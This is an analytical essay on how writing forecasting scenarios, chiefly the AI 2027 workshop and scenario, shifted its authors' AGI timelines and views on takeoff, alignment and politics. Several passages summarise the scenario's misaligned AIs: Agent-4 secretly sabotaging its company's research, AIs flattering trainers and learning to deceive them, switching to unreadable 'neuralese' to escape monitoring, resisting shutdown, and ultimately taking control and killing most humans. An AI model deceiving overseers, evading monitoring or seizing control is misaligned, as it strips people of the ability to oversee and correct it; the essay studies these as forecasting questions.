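Ana's and Ben's forecasts for superintelligence start 12 years apart. The first three stages of Ana's story reduce the gap only to nine years, and then stage 4 cuts it to one. They mainly disagree about whether an AI that can do the coding will soon be able to do the rest of the research. They disagree little about what happens once AI can do all AI research, and arguing about how fast AI coding will improve would hardly have affected their disagreement about superintelligence.

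The medians don't show why Ben reacts so little to the first three stages. He may have expected them anyway, in which case he would learn little from seeing them happen. Or he may think them unlikely but nearly irrelevant, because he considers coding a small part of research. To find out, Ana would have to ask him how probable he thinks each stage is.

Those probabilities also show how a scenario could change Ben's forecast. Suppose he thinks that, after stage 3, stage 4 has a 10% chance of following on schedule. He gives superintelligence an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2035 if it does, and 15% if it doesn't. His overall probability after stage 3 is then 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.15, or 21.5%. If Ana's account of how an AI would learn to choose good experiments persuades him that stage 4 has a 50% chance, and his other two estimates stay the same, the overall probability rises to 47.5%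 and his median after stage 3 drops from 2041 to around 2036. His forecast changes only because he finds stage 4 more plausible, an effect Kokotajlo says writing can have on an author.

These questions get harder to answer as the story gets stranger. If Ben thought stage 4 had a one-in-a-thousand chance, he would have to imagine a world where he had been badly wrong about AI, and guess what else he would then believe. A detailed scenario also includes incidental events, such as an election result, and two readers may disagree about which ones matter.

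### What participants and readers made of it

Lifland and Griffin didn't say how many people attended. Of the 23 who filled out the feedback survey, nearly all said the workshop was a good use of their time. Respondents generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion, and the organisers thought a workshop with a much larger share of writing might work better.

These answers measure satisfaction. A participant can enjoy the day, or value writing because it is fun or helps them explain themselves, without changing any forecast. Lifland thought the workshop was valuable mostly because it got people to do something they had already wanted to do. He recommended that people spend more time writing scenarios, but did not say whether the workshop had changed anyone's forecast dates.

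Six participants agreed to share their scenarios publicly, three of them anonymously. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecast of training costs Kokotajlo had adapted in 2021, was one of the three named participants. A reader checked a figure in her rough notes by calculating how much computation 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do in a month at half their maximum speed. The result, about 6.5×10²⁵ operations, was reasonably close to what Epoch AI thought Google had used to train its Gemini Ultra model. But Epoch AI's estimate had been 9×10²⁵ when Cotra wrote, and by the time of this exchange its notebook gave 7.7×10²⁵ and its website 5×10²⁵. The computation used to train an existing model, the starting point of the scenario, was therefore uncertain by almost a factor of two.

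### Beliefs before and after

The workshop report gives no median forecasts from before or after the writing. The AI Futures Project later listed the AGI median of 2038 that Lifland had entered in a workshop survey, but this is a single forecast, and he didn't attribute it to the workshop.

Forecasts collected only once can't show whether anyone changed their mind. Suppose the typical participant leaves a workshop with a median forecast of 2035. The participants might have arrived with that same forecast, or they might have started at 2045 and persuaded each other to choose an earlier date. Half might also have moved five years earlier and half five years later, in which case the writing had a large effect on each person but none on the group's average. People who volunteer to spend a day writing about superintelligence also probably expect it sooner than most, so the group's dates would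 be early even if the exercise had no effect.

In the invented example, Ben's conditional medians fall from 2045 to 2031 over the stages, but he gives all of them in one sitting, about events that haven't happened. They could easily be mistaken for a record of changing beliefs, but his actual median is still 2045 unless Ana's story persuades him of something. The two columns also have to agree by stage 5, because superintelligence has arrived by then.

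The organisers could have measured the change with little extra work by asking each participant for a median forecast on arrival, after the first session and after the second. The first session was for writing and the second mostly for discussion, so the change during the first would have given a rough estimate of the effect of writing, and the change during the second a rough estimate of the effect of other people's arguments. Some participants could have spent the first session listing arguments instead, as a comparison group.

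Later versions of the workshop moved away from such measurements. Romeo Dean and a co-organiser ran one for AISST, a student AI safety group at Harvard, with two hours of reading and discussion followed by four hours that alternated between silent writing and small-group discussion. They dropped the questions about superintelligence and doom in each other's scenarios, and thought this improved the workshop. Instead, participants forecast seven measures of AI performance for 31 January 2025, including scores on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and SWE-bench (fixing real software problems). These forecasts could soon be checked, but seven were too many for the time available, and the organisers would have preferred about three.

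Lifland and Griffin also added a template for a simplified version that ran at The Curve, an AI conference, in late 2024. Participants had 35 minutes to write about the run-up to the first AGI and 40 minutes to write about what came after.

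## AI 2027: how the authors' dates moved during drafting

Lifland started the first draft of what became *AI 2027* in January 2024, the same month he gave his median of 2038 in the workshop survey. He wrote most of it, with a little help from Kokotajlo, who hadn't yet left OpenAI. Thomas Larsen, the founder of the Center for AI Policy, joined around the middle of the year. The team worked for another nine months and published the scenario on 3 April 2025.

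Lifland told Filan that Kokotajlo supplied the vision and much of the high-level narrative, although Lifland, Larsen and Kokotajlo all worked on every part of the story. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, worked part-time on the forecasts of computing power and security. Near the end, Lifland concentrated on the timelines and takeoff forecasts, while Larsen did much of the drafting. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging but takes no credit for the forecast.

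Before AI 2027, Kokotajlo wrote detailed internal reports at OpenAI on how the race to AGI might unfold, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). In an introduction reposted by a forum user, Manuel, he presented the new scenario as the rest of his 2021 story, the part he said he had "chickened out" of publishing. If working out such a story can change someone's forecast dates, Kokotajlo's may have changed years before he drafted AI 2027.

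*AI 2027* opens in mid-2025 with AI agents that are impressive but unreliable. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, focuses on AIs that can speed up AI research, and by early 2026 they are making its algorithms improve 50% faster. In early 2027 China steals OpenBrain's best model, and the company's AIs come close to automating all coding. About a year later, after several generations of AIs have helped build their successors, OpenBrain has superintelligence. Along the way its researchers find signs that one model, Agent-4, is secretly working against them, and someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, it decides not to, AIs gradually take control of everything, and in 2030 they kill nearly all humans with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer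 design and humans stay in charge, though a small group of them holds most of the power.

### The medians during drafting

The AI Futures Project collected the two main forecasters' medians for AGI in January 2026, with their reasons where anyone remembered them.

| Time | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Stated reason for the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | Lifland, down from about 2050 in 2022: probably faster progress than he expected, such as GPT-4, and perhaps an update by Ajeya Cotra |
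| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 | Lifland: at least partly, time spent around people with shorter timelines |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 | Lifland: early versions of the timelines model, and higher RE-Bench scores than he would have guessed |
| February 2025 | 2028 | No new figure | Kokotajlo: mainly the "benchmarks and gaps" argument |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Lifland: the results of the finished timelines model |

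Kokotajlo had predicted since 2022, before the draft was begun, that AGI would arrive in 2027, and the team used that date in the story. Lifland explained Kokotajlo's reasoning to Filan. In early 2024, Kokotajlo felt that AIs were already very good at most things except long-horizon agency, which means making steady progress on a task with many steps, and noticing and fixing mistakes along the way. Companies hadn't yet trained AIs much on such tasks, and he thought a few more orders of magnitude of training might be enough. He also thought that, if trends continued, AIs would reach the top score on every benchmark he could think of by the end of 2027.

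Kokotajlo's statements from the period are informal and don't all concern the same milestone. In November 2023 he gave 2027 as his median for when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. In February 2024 he said he expected to need his money within about three years, because he put the chance of AGI by then at 50%. The project's list has no quote from him for January 2024, but in January 2025, after a year of work on the scenario, he wrote that he "still" had 2027 as his median.

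A month later he moved to 2028, mainly because of Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic's benchmarks and gaps argument. He had originally expected AGI in 2027 partly because he thought AIs would soon reach the top score on every benchmark. But an AI with top scores might still be a long way from being able to do the job, so Lifland and Jurkovic listed what it would still have to learn and estimated how long each item would take.

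Kokotajlo already knew a crude version of the argument, which he later recalled had helped him arrive at 2027 in the first place. So the estimates probably moved him in 2025 more than the idea that there were gaps. He also thought the slowdown in pretraining, the first stage of AI training, had probably prepared him to accept the argument, so the model may partly have quantified a doubt that came from the news.

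Lifland's median moved by seven years over the same period, for more mixed reasons. The change in mid-2024 is especially hard to judge. In 2021, when his median was 2060, he had applied a rule of thumb that people interested in AI and AI safety are biased towards short timelines, or became interested because they had them. Three years later, spending time with such people helped to bring his own median forward. They may have had good arguments, or he may have drifted towards their views. He doesn't name them, but his partner on the draft had a median of 2027, so some of that time was probably spent working on the project.

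### Extending the time horizon trend

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes the finished model, which the AI Futures Project released alongside *AI 2027*. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. To meet their full definition, a company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

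The simpler of their two methods extends METR's trend in time horizons:

1. Start from the best current AI. In early 2025 this was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate.
2. Decide how long the horizon must be for a superhuman coder. Lifland's middle estimate was 10 years of human work and Jurkovic's was a month and a half.
3. Estimate how quickly the horizon doubles. METR had measured about seven months per doubling since 2019 but only three and a half since 2024, and the forecasters settled on about four and a half.
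4. Decide whether doublings will keep taking the same time. Lifland gave a 45% chance that they would, a 45% chance that each would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more.
5. Add about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtract about one because companies have better models internally than they have released.
6. Speed everything up to allow for AIs helping with AI research.

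A work year is 2,000 hours, so going from 15 minutes to 10 work years takes a little over 16 doublings. At four and a half months each, they take about six years, which leads to 2031. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, they take about three years, which leads to 2028. Lifland expected this kind of acceleration based on the intuition that someone who can manage a very long project already has most of the planning and error-correcting skills needed for one twice as long. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks, by contrast, may require many new skills.

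When each doubling is faster than the last, the length of the required horizon has very little effect on the forecast date. Lifland's range for the horizon ran up to 1,200 years, 120 times his middle estimate. The extra doublings would add about two and a half years at a constant pace, but they add only about four months at the accelerating pace because each one takes just a few weeks by then. This helps explain how Lifland and Jurkovic both got a median of 2027 from this method despite disagreeing so much about the horizon.

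The actual model uses single numbers for only a few of these inputs, such as the 15-minute starting point and the 10% change per doubling. The forecasters gave ranges for most of the others, and a computer drew values from these ranges thousands of times, calculating a date each time. Half of Lifland's dates fell before August 2027, and the middle 80% ran from October 2025 to 2039. His median was earlier than either date in the worked example mainly because of the last step, in which AIs speed up research before they can do all of the coding. The team later concluded that it had overstated this effect.

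### Benchmarks and gaps

The other method starts from RE-Bench, the test of AI research skills that had surprised Lifland in December 2024. In the version he and Jurkovic used, the typical human expert scored 0.66 after eight hours, and the best AI had reached about 0.6. They counted the benchmark as saturated at a score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could average. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the top scores over time, which projected a score of 1.5 sometime in 2026.

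The forecasters then listed the gaps between an AI that saturates RE-Bench and a superhuman coder. Each gap has a milestone that adds one requirement to those of the previous milestone. The forecasters estimated how many months it would take to cross each gap at the 2024 pace of AI progress. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
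| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doing tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Handling large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working from a vague request without automatic tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Managing several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialising in an AI company's own work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Becoming cheap and fast enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they hadn't thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
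| Sum of these medians, in months | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums are only a rough guide, because the estimates have long tails and the median of a total is usually higher than the total of the medians. The model also converts these months into less calendar time, because the AI speeds up research on its successors as it crosses the gaps. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast. The model counts algorithms as half of AI progress and growth in computing power as the other half, so overall progress would be nearly five times as fast as in 2024. With Lifland's middle values, this shrinks his 42.5 months to a little under two years. Saturation in 2026 then puts the superhuman coder in 2028, and his full simulation gave a median of December 2028. Jurkovic's median was 2027 and FutureSearch's was 2032.

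FutureSearch expected the shortest delay from the task-length gap, so its later date came from the other items on the list. Its forecasters were especially worried about work without automatic feedback. They pointed out that AI agents on RE-Bench had checked their scores about 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts, and that people in ordinary jobs can't check a score that often.

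The two methods aren't independent, because Lifland calculated the largest gap on his list, the time horizon gap, from much the same doubling times and chances of acceleration as in the simpler method. If he was wrong about those, both dates are wrong in the same direction. His estimates for most of the smaller gaps are intuitive guesses. For example, he thought managing several connected projects would take only 1.4 months because an AI that had reached that stage would already have most of the skills.

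Lifland's overall median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the medians of 2027 and 2028 he got from the model's two methods. He chose a later date because the framework might be poor or have left something out, and because other ways of forecasting seemed to point to later dates. He then added a year to get from a superhuman coder to AGI, which gave 2031.

### Did the story move anyone's dates?

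In these explanations, neither Kokotajlo nor Lifland names the story as a reason for changing a date. The omission doesn't prove much, because Lifland's notes are short and he wrote them long after some of the changes. But he is willing to credit writing, since he told Filan that failing to write a realistic ending with a long slowdown had been a valuable exercise. If he remembered a plot problem that had moved his median, he would probably have mentioned it.

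The directions of the changes are also evidence that the model influenced them. It moved Kokotajlo's forecast a year later and helped to move Lifland's several years earlier, bringing both closer to its own results. Their forecasts were 11 years apart when Lifland started the draft and three years apart at publication. Kokotajlo moved away from 2027, the date in his own story, while the team was finishing it. If the story had persuaded both men that its dates were plausible, Lifland should have moved towards 2027 and Kokotajlo should have stayed there.

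Lifland's case is less clear. In early 2024 he was writing a scenario based on Kokotajlo's median when his own was about a decade later. Over the next 15 months he moved most of the way towards it. One would expect this shift whether writing out a path to early AGI made it seem more plausible to him or its vivid detail misled him. The model doesn't rule out either effect, since he chose many of its inputs by intuition. Someone who has spent a year imagining how AIs might automate coding in 2027 may estimate three months for a gap that an outsider would put at eleven.

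Jurkovic and FutureSearch's forecasters contributed to the timelines forecast but didn't write the story, which makes them the closest thing to a comparison group. Jurkovic's overall median for a superhuman coder was 2028, two years earlier than Lifland's, and FutureSearch's was 2033. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz, one of the FutureSearch forecasters, praised the other forecasters' work but disagreed with their dates. Since the non-authors' medians fell on both sides of Lifland's, there is no sign that writing the story was associated with expecting AGI sooner. But this is a handful of people, nobody assigned them at random, and Jurkovic worked closely with Lifland.

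The setup of the story also gave the team little chance to test the date as they wrote. They wrote forward from 2025, asking what would happen next, but Kokotajlo's median was an input, so they already had a rough idea of when AGI would arrive. They could discover how companies, governments and AIs might behave on that schedule. To learn about the schedule itself, they would have had to reach 2027 in the draft and find that the necessary research couldn't plausibly be finished by then.

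### Why the story stayed in 2027

By publication, the story's AGI date was a year earlier than Kokotajlo's median and four years earlier than Lifland's. In a comment on *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Kokotajlo corrected the impression that events after publication had moved him to 2028. He had moved before publication, but by then "it was too late to rewrite the whole thing". The team considered shifting everything back by about a year but decided this would take a lot of time without changing any of the story's implications.

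Lifland told Filan that moving the story to 2028 or 2029, or making takeoff twice as fast or slow, would have taken a lot of work, so the team made few changes of that kind. The computing power figures were much easier to adjust, because small changes did not affect the plot. Dates are harder to change because so many events depend on them. For example, the leak about Agent-4 comes in October 2027. If it came a year later, it would fall just before an American presidential election, when the White House might well react differently. The authors would also have needed to invent another year of AI progress before the crisis and decide what China did during that year.

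Different parts of *AI 2027* therefore reflect its authors' beliefs at different times. Its AGI date reflects Kokotajlo's view in early 2024, while its order of milestones draws partly on the later takeoff forecast. In a passage on how Agent-3 might learn to deceive its trainers, *AI 2027* notes that new evidence had appeared since the passage was written. A spreadsheet recalculates every date when someone changes an assumption, but someone revising a long story has to find and rewrite every affected scene. Writers are therefore likely to tolerate small disagreements between the story and their beliefs until these become large enough to justify a new draft.

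Choosing 2027 was still reasonable. Lifland said that basically all the team members thought it was the most likely year for takeoff or close to it, and the authors noted in a footnote on the front page that the scenario showed something like their mode and that their medians were somewhat later. Astral Codex Ten put the warning in its subtitle, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and suggested reading the story as an 80th percentile fast scenario, with about a 20% chance of things going at least that fast, which is compatible with 2027 being the mode.

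The timelines model gives this defence some support. In Lifland's results from benchmarks and gaps, the most likely year for a superhuman coder was 2027, and in his results from the time horizon trend it was 2026. But in the story, the AIs also have to progress from superhuman coder to AGI before the end of 2027. Lifland's rule of adding a year to the median would usually put AGI in 2028 if the superhuman coder came in 2027.

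The story's 2027 date was Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing, but only close to the mode by the time of publication. This shift required no change to the plot, so comparing the drafts would not reveal it. Kokotajlo has said that the team would have rewritten the story if the model had persuaded them that 2027 was no longer plausible. The unchanged date therefore shows that they still took 2027 seriously in April 2025, but not whether Kokotajlo's median was 2027 or 2028.

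## AI 2027: changed views on takeoff, alignment and politics

Neither Kokotajlo nor Lifland credited the story with changing his forecast dates, but their co-author Scott Alexander listed ten other things he had "updated on after working on the scenario". His list, published on Astral Codex Ten as *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, covers how fast AI could improve, which of its abilities would alarm governments and who would end up making the decisions. Alexander spoke only for himself and gave no probabilities, before or after, so readers can't tell how much any of these beliefs changed.

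His wording also leaves open which part of the work changed his mind. When Alexander joined to help with the prose, the forecast already existed as what he called a giant spreadsheet. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, recorded for the launch, he said he had been thinking about AI for ten or fifteen years and tried to read most of what was going on in the field. So he probably knew the main arguments already. He read the story before he helped write it, and he said that reading a specific story made the arguments much more concrete. He also said he learned a huge amount from talking to the forecasters.

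### Fast progress without more chips

The most important item on the list is what Alexander calls the software-only singularity. Sceptics of a fast takeoff argue that a shortage of computing power slows AI research, and that factory construction and regulation slow the use of AI in the economy. If both bottlenecks matter, takeoff lasts decades, as AIs get a little smarter, automate a little more of the economy, including the chip factories, and use the new chips to get a little smarter again.

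The *AI 2027* team doubts that the first bottleneck limits progress that much. Alexander assumed, as the timelines model does, that algorithms and computing power contribute equally to AI progress. He estimated that if algorithms improved ten times as fast, AI overall would improve five times as fast, even without more chips.

The sceptics reply that finding better algorithms takes experiments, and experiments take computing power. Patel added that if companies were held back by a shortage of researchers, OpenAI would be hiring every mathematics PhD from Harvard. Kokotajlo largely accepted this, telling Patel that the team assumed massive diminishing returns from running more AI researchers in parallel. The team expected the speed-up to come from AIs that think much faster than people and have better "research taste", meaning they choose experiments that teach them more for the same computing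 power. The team also asked human researchers how much faster their AI work would go with a lot of AI help but no extra computing power, and most said somewhat faster.

The takeoff forecast that the AI Futures Project published with the story uses a model to get from "somewhat faster" to superintelligence within a year. For each milestone, the forecasters estimate how long humans alone would need to reach the next one, then divide that time by how much the AIs at that stage speed up research. Kokotajlo told Patel that a superhuman coder would speed up algorithmic progress roughly 5 times, and a superhuman AI researcher roughly 25 times. In an invented example, if humans would need three years for the first step and 20 years for the second, these speed-ups would shorten the steps to about seven months and ten months.

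So Alexander changed his mind about takeoff at least partly because of a quantitative model and a survey. The speed of takeoff in the story also came from a model. Kokotajlo recalled that the team's first practice scenario used a simplified version of researcher Tom Davidson's existing takeoff model. He and Lifland could no longer remember how much their later modelling had changed the pace.

Two other items on the list depend on the same conclusion. Alexander came to think that open models, which anyone can download, would matter little. In April 2025 he put them a year or two behind the leading companies' models. If takeoff also lasts a year or two, then when the leading models pass human level, the open models are only somewhat better than the best AIs of 2025 and can't act as a check on a superintelligence. The argument fails if the lag is a few months or takeoff lasts ten years.

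He also came away with the impression that safety would depend on a few company insiders, because there would be no time for a grassroots campaign or new laws. The important factors would be how much the leadership cares, how skilled the safety team is, and how much ordinary employees complain. He therefore opposed campaigns urging safety-minded people to quit AI companies, though he warned that he hadn't checked this advice with experts. He took the phrase "ten people on the inside" from an existing LessWrong post, and Kokotajlo made a similar point to Patel about ten alignment experts in a silo, so the idea was already circulating.

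The changed views on alignment and politics both follow from the changed view on takeoff, which is less certain than the list suggests. When Filan interviewed Lifland in 2026, Lifland's median estimate for the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence was two years, but he thought there was about a 20% chance it would take more than ten.

### Hackers, China and unreadable messages

Alexander also concluded that hacking would be the first AI skill to matter to governments, or one of the first, ahead of help with biological weapons. AIs were improving especially quickly at coding, hacking requires no laboratory supplies, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. He expected governments to respond by restricting open models and resisting any pause that might let China's automated hackers get ahead. He thought they probably wouldn't fully nationalise the AI companies but would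 treat them more like uranium miners. One benefit would be that officials might already have some rules in place by the time AIs could help make a bioweapon.

Someone writing a scenario month by month has to decide questions like whether hacking or bioterrorism will frighten a president first, which an essayist can leave open. Still, Alexander's reasons would be just as good in an essay, and he doesn't say that he used to expect the opposite order.

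Alexander's item on China is the one he most clearly connected with the story. If the first country to get superintelligence can dominate all the others, a country about to come second has a strong reason to do something drastic. If everyone can see that America will get there three months before China, China might consider bombing American data centres, or the two countries might make a deal. Alexander told Patel that when he first read the scenario, which was other people's work at the time, he thought, in effect, that this was why people worried so much about an arms race, and that of course there would be one in that situation. He had known about the worry before, and the sequence of events made the reason for it obvious.

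The item on AI communication comes from comparing the two endings. In the ending where AIs take over, they switch from reasoning in English to "neuralese", exchanging the strings of numbers that neural networks use internally. Neuralese is faster and carries more information than English, but researchers can no longer read the AIs' reasoning or their messages to each other. In the other ending, the company accepts less capable AIs so that they keep reasoning in English, and it uses older models, which are too limited to plot anything, to check what the new ones write.

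Writing two endings from one starting point makes a decision like this stand out. However, the authors chose what would differ between the endings, so the story is no evidence that humanity would really survive because AIs used English. The case for English has to rest on the argument that AIs can't organise a plot if people can read all their messages. Alexander pointed out a possible exception, which is that the technology behind neuralese might also produce simple AIs that can translate it, and monitoring could then start again.

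### A million robots a month

Alexander included "potential for very fast automation" on his list, though he admitted he was sceptical of it. In the story, superintelligences transform industry within about a year. He had argued with Kokotajlo about one of the estimates behind this, that production would reach a million robots a month one year after the AIs start trying to get them. By Alexander's rough figures, that is about four times Tesla's rate of car production.

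The argument for it starts with Willow Run, the factory Ford built for the American government in the Second World War. It was producing a bomber an hour about three years after the original request. The team thought superintelligences could do something similar three times as fast, because they wouldn't make the silly mistakes people made in the 1940s and governments racing each other would clear obstacles. The factories would also be affordable, since OpenAI was already worth more than all the American car companies except Tesla combined.

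Patel objected that humanoid robots are much more complicated than bombers, and Alexander answered that modern car factories are also much more sophisticated than the factories that made the bombers. Asked when an automated economy could keep going without people, Patel guessed around 2040, about a decade later than in the story.

Alexander had rewritten the story several times and could defend every step of this argument to a sceptical interviewer, but he still didn't believe the conclusion. He said he had only "vague heuristics" to object with, while the forecasters had researched the question carefully. His disbelief is slight evidence against the worry that people come to believe whatever they imagine in detail. Since he put the item on a list of updates, he presumably found fast automation more plausible than before, though he still didn't expect it.

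### Colleagues, research and war games

Contact with the forecasters probably explains Alexander's changed views better than writing does. He told Patel that he kept asking Kokotajlo whether the team had considered some problem, and that the answer was nearly always that they had written a supplement about it. In his own post, he said the supplements turned the scenario from a "cool story" into a serious contribution to the debate.

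Alexander's views on alignment, the problem of getting AIs to adopt the goals people intend, suggest the same thing. He put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 20%, the lowest on the team, while Kokotajlo's figure was about 70%. He thought the usual mix of training might simply produce AIs with acceptable goals. He knew that many people found this very unlikely, but said he hadn't yet had the discussion that would make their view stick in his head. Rewriting an ending in which AIs kill nearly everyone evidently hadn't made it stick, and he seems to have expected that a conversation might. He also said he had become more hopeful, but he attributed this partly to how AI had developed, through language models instead of game-playing agents.

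Conversation can change people's views without any writing. Patel said that before the interview he had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion three or four times while talking to people and looking for rebuttals.

Some of the material also came from tabletop exercises. The last item on Alexander's list is about which of a superintelligence's inventions would matter most, and it begins with lie detectors. A reliable one would change what rival countries could safely agree to. He told Patel that the outcome of several war games had depended on the invention of a perfect lie detector. Players in these games work forwards one step at a time, as scenario writers do, but they must also respond to moves that other people chose, which a single writer would find hard to imitate.

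Kokotajlo's politics also changed in these years. He told Patel that about three years earlier he had opposed nationalising the AI companies, and that he had since come to favour it, though he wasn't sure. He had also wanted AI companies to keep their research secret, so that a responsible leader could use its head start to make AI safe. By 2025 he wanted much more openness, with hundreds of experts in different organisations checking the safety work. He said he had lost faith in the companies because so many of the people in them seemed to be planning no serious slowdown. He had worked at one of them for two years. He didn't mention the story as a reason for the change.

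Events changed Lifland's view of how close the race between AI companies would be. When the team started writing in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to be ahead, so the story has one dominant American company. By the time of publication the race looked closer, and Lifland told Filan that he now definitely thought several companies would be close together. This matters for the politics of the story because companies at a similar level could check each other's power, but would have to race each other as well as China. The team noticed the change before publication but, as with the dates, did not revise the plot.

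### The ending the team couldn't write

The hopeful ending of *AI 2027* depends on luck. The company slows down for a few months, and this turns out to be long enough to solve alignment. The authors attached a warning that they didn't endorse many of the actions in this ending. Lifland said they couldn't write a realistic ending that went well even if two or three months weren't enough.

One of the authors later outlined such a draft for a reader. In it, the leading American and Chinese projects both stop when they find egregious evidence that their AIs have the wrong goals. The two countries sign a treaty against building AI smarter than humans and enforce it by controlling computing power. The best experts then spend one to 20 years or longer on alignment, under rules that prevent any single group from controlling the AIs. Finally, a large share of humanity votes and bargains over what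 the finished AI should do.

Lifland valued the attempt because the team learned how hard it was to justify the geopolitical assumptions that a long slowdown needs. Some of this difficulty is surely real. Both countries have to stop at about the same time, be able to check on each other, and keep the agreement through several changes of leadership. If a treaty has a 5% chance of collapsing in any given year, it has about a 90% chance of lasting two years but only a 36% chance of lasting 20. The calculation doesn't require a story, but it is easier to ignore in a policy proposal than in a story that has to cover all 20 years.

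The failure also reflects where the writers started. Their draft had to branch off from a story in which China has stolen the leading model, is only months behind, and has strong reasons to keep going. The failure is therefore evidence about last-minute pauses, but much weaker evidence about a treaty signed years earlier, before the race got so close.

The writers' sense of what is realistic also matters. The reader who received the outline replied that big changes of strategy always sound unrealistic in advance. People would have laughed at a forecaster who predicted that European countries would accept the loss of their colonies, or that a Soviet leader would let the republics leave. This is a good objection. Lifland already thought the published story contained too few strange events, and a team that rejects sudden political reversals as implausible will find it very hard to write a treaty.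 Such a reversal would also come just after a frightening discovery about AI, when governments might be willing to do things they would normally refuse to do.

The exercise should therefore worry someone who had assumed that the two countries could easily agree to stop at the last moment. It should have less effect on someone who already expected this to be hard, as Kokotajlo seems to have. He called his 70% "infamously high" and said that too many things had to go right, including a slowdown that didn't hand the lead to China. No author has said how much the failed draft changed any probability. The group did publish a positive plan the following year, in *AI 2040: Plan A*.

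### Giving the AIs a goal

The AI Futures Project's *AI Goals Forecast* is the best example of the story leading to new research. Lifland told Filan that the team needed to know what the AIs wanted, and why, at each point in the plot. Nobody knew, so the team wrote out hypotheses on a whiteboard. The list grew into the forecast, and the team put the hypothesis it found most likely into the story.

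The forecast gives arguments for and against each kind of goal an AI might develop. The AI might adopt the goals its developers intended, or follow the Spec, the document in which a company describes how its AI should behave. It might instead pursue a proxy, something that merely coincided with high reward in training. A related possibility is that it comes to value, for their own sake, things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as power. The story uses this last hypothesis. The forecast supports it by arguing that many such goals would earn high reward in training, but also gives the counterargument that the intended goals would too.

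A final category, all other goals, contains the vast majority of the possibilities. The objection in the forecast is that it is hard to tell a plausible story about why an AI would develop most specific goals of this kind. Scenario writers use the same test to choose a plot, but it could mislead here. If there are a thousand such goals and each has a 0.03% chance, they have a 30% chance together, even though no single one is likely enough to include in the plot.

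To write the story, the team also had to explain how the AIs' goals would develop. At first the AIs flatter people, because training rewards answers that sound good. Later they acquire drives of their own, which the company notices but fails to train away completely. Eventually an AI becomes capable enough to reflect on its conflicting drives, much as people do in philosophy, and settles on a single framework. Lifland said the team felt there were no good accounts of this process and wanted to produce the best one it could.

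None of this seems to have changed the authors' minds about whether alignment would fail. When Filan asked how they had decided the AIs would be misaligned, Lifland said misalignment was probably the team's median view going in, and that views are hard to change. They had tried to stay open to changing it, but had no model of alignment comparable to the one for takeoff. Lifland remained "generally confused" about the chance of success.

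Other parts of the plot also came from opinions that predated the scenario. In many stories about dangerous AI, the AI escapes from its company. Agent-4 instead stays and sabotages the company's research, because the company has far more computing power than an escaped AI could get and will eventually put its AIs in charge. Lifland credited this idea to Kokotajlo, who he said had been making the argument for a while. A reader could easily mistake it for something the team discovered by writing *AI 2027*.

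### Larsen's later reservations

Thomas Larsen, who drafted much of the final text, later listed his largest disagreements with it. Apart from the dates, he thought the story understated how strange the world would become once AIs were better than the best humans at everything. He expected them to become wildly superhuman within a few months. He thought they might build tiny self-copying robots that multiply as fast as living things, and would be so persuasive that they wouldn't need to spend several years keeping up the appearance of human control, as they do in the race ending.

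According to Astral Codex Ten, the team had already debated whether to include superhuman persuasion at all, and ended up weakly predicting that it was possible. Alexander argued that the most charismatic people are rare extremes of a bell curve, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the most charismatic human alive marked the limit of what is possible. He thought the plot would work without superhuman persuasion. Larsen thought much stronger persuasion would make the takeover faster.

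Larsen also found the slowdown ending a bit unrealistic. He gave about a 40% chance of a slowdown lasting a few months, and about a 30% chance that one would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, for a combined chance of roughly 12%. A colleague who had worked on these questions with him for more than a year put the chance that a slowdown would be enough at around 65%, counting cases where hardly any slowdown was needed. That would raise the combined chance to 26%.

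Larsen's doubts resemble those of a reviewer in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Larsen used to do safety research. The reviewer called the race ending the only realistic path in the scenario and said the slowdown ending contained "wildly optimistic miracles". Larsen didn't say when he formed his doubts or whether writing the scenario contributed to them, so he may have had them all along. He still stood by most of the story and thought its main achievement was to show a coherent takeoff from beginning to end.

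Kokotajlo agreed with him about the superhuman AIs and the slowdown, and added two complaints. Agent-4 puts up too little resistance when the company shuts it down, and the company's leaders and the president cooperate peacefully on their committee. Kokotajlo would have expected purges and power struggles until one of them became dictator.

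## AI 2027: errors and omissions found by critics

Kokotajlo's team offered rewards to people who found mistakes in its forecasts, and paid $500 each to Peter Johnson, who posted his objections on Reddit and LessWrong, and a physicist who writes under the name titotal. Both focused on the timelines model, which estimates when a superhuman coder will arrive. Their criticisms together pushed back the median date from one of the model's two methods by more than two years.

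### An infinite time horizon

Within weeks of publication, Johnson objected that the model would predict AGI within a few years even if it started from "a sloth with an abacus", according to the *AI 2027* team's roundup of reactions.

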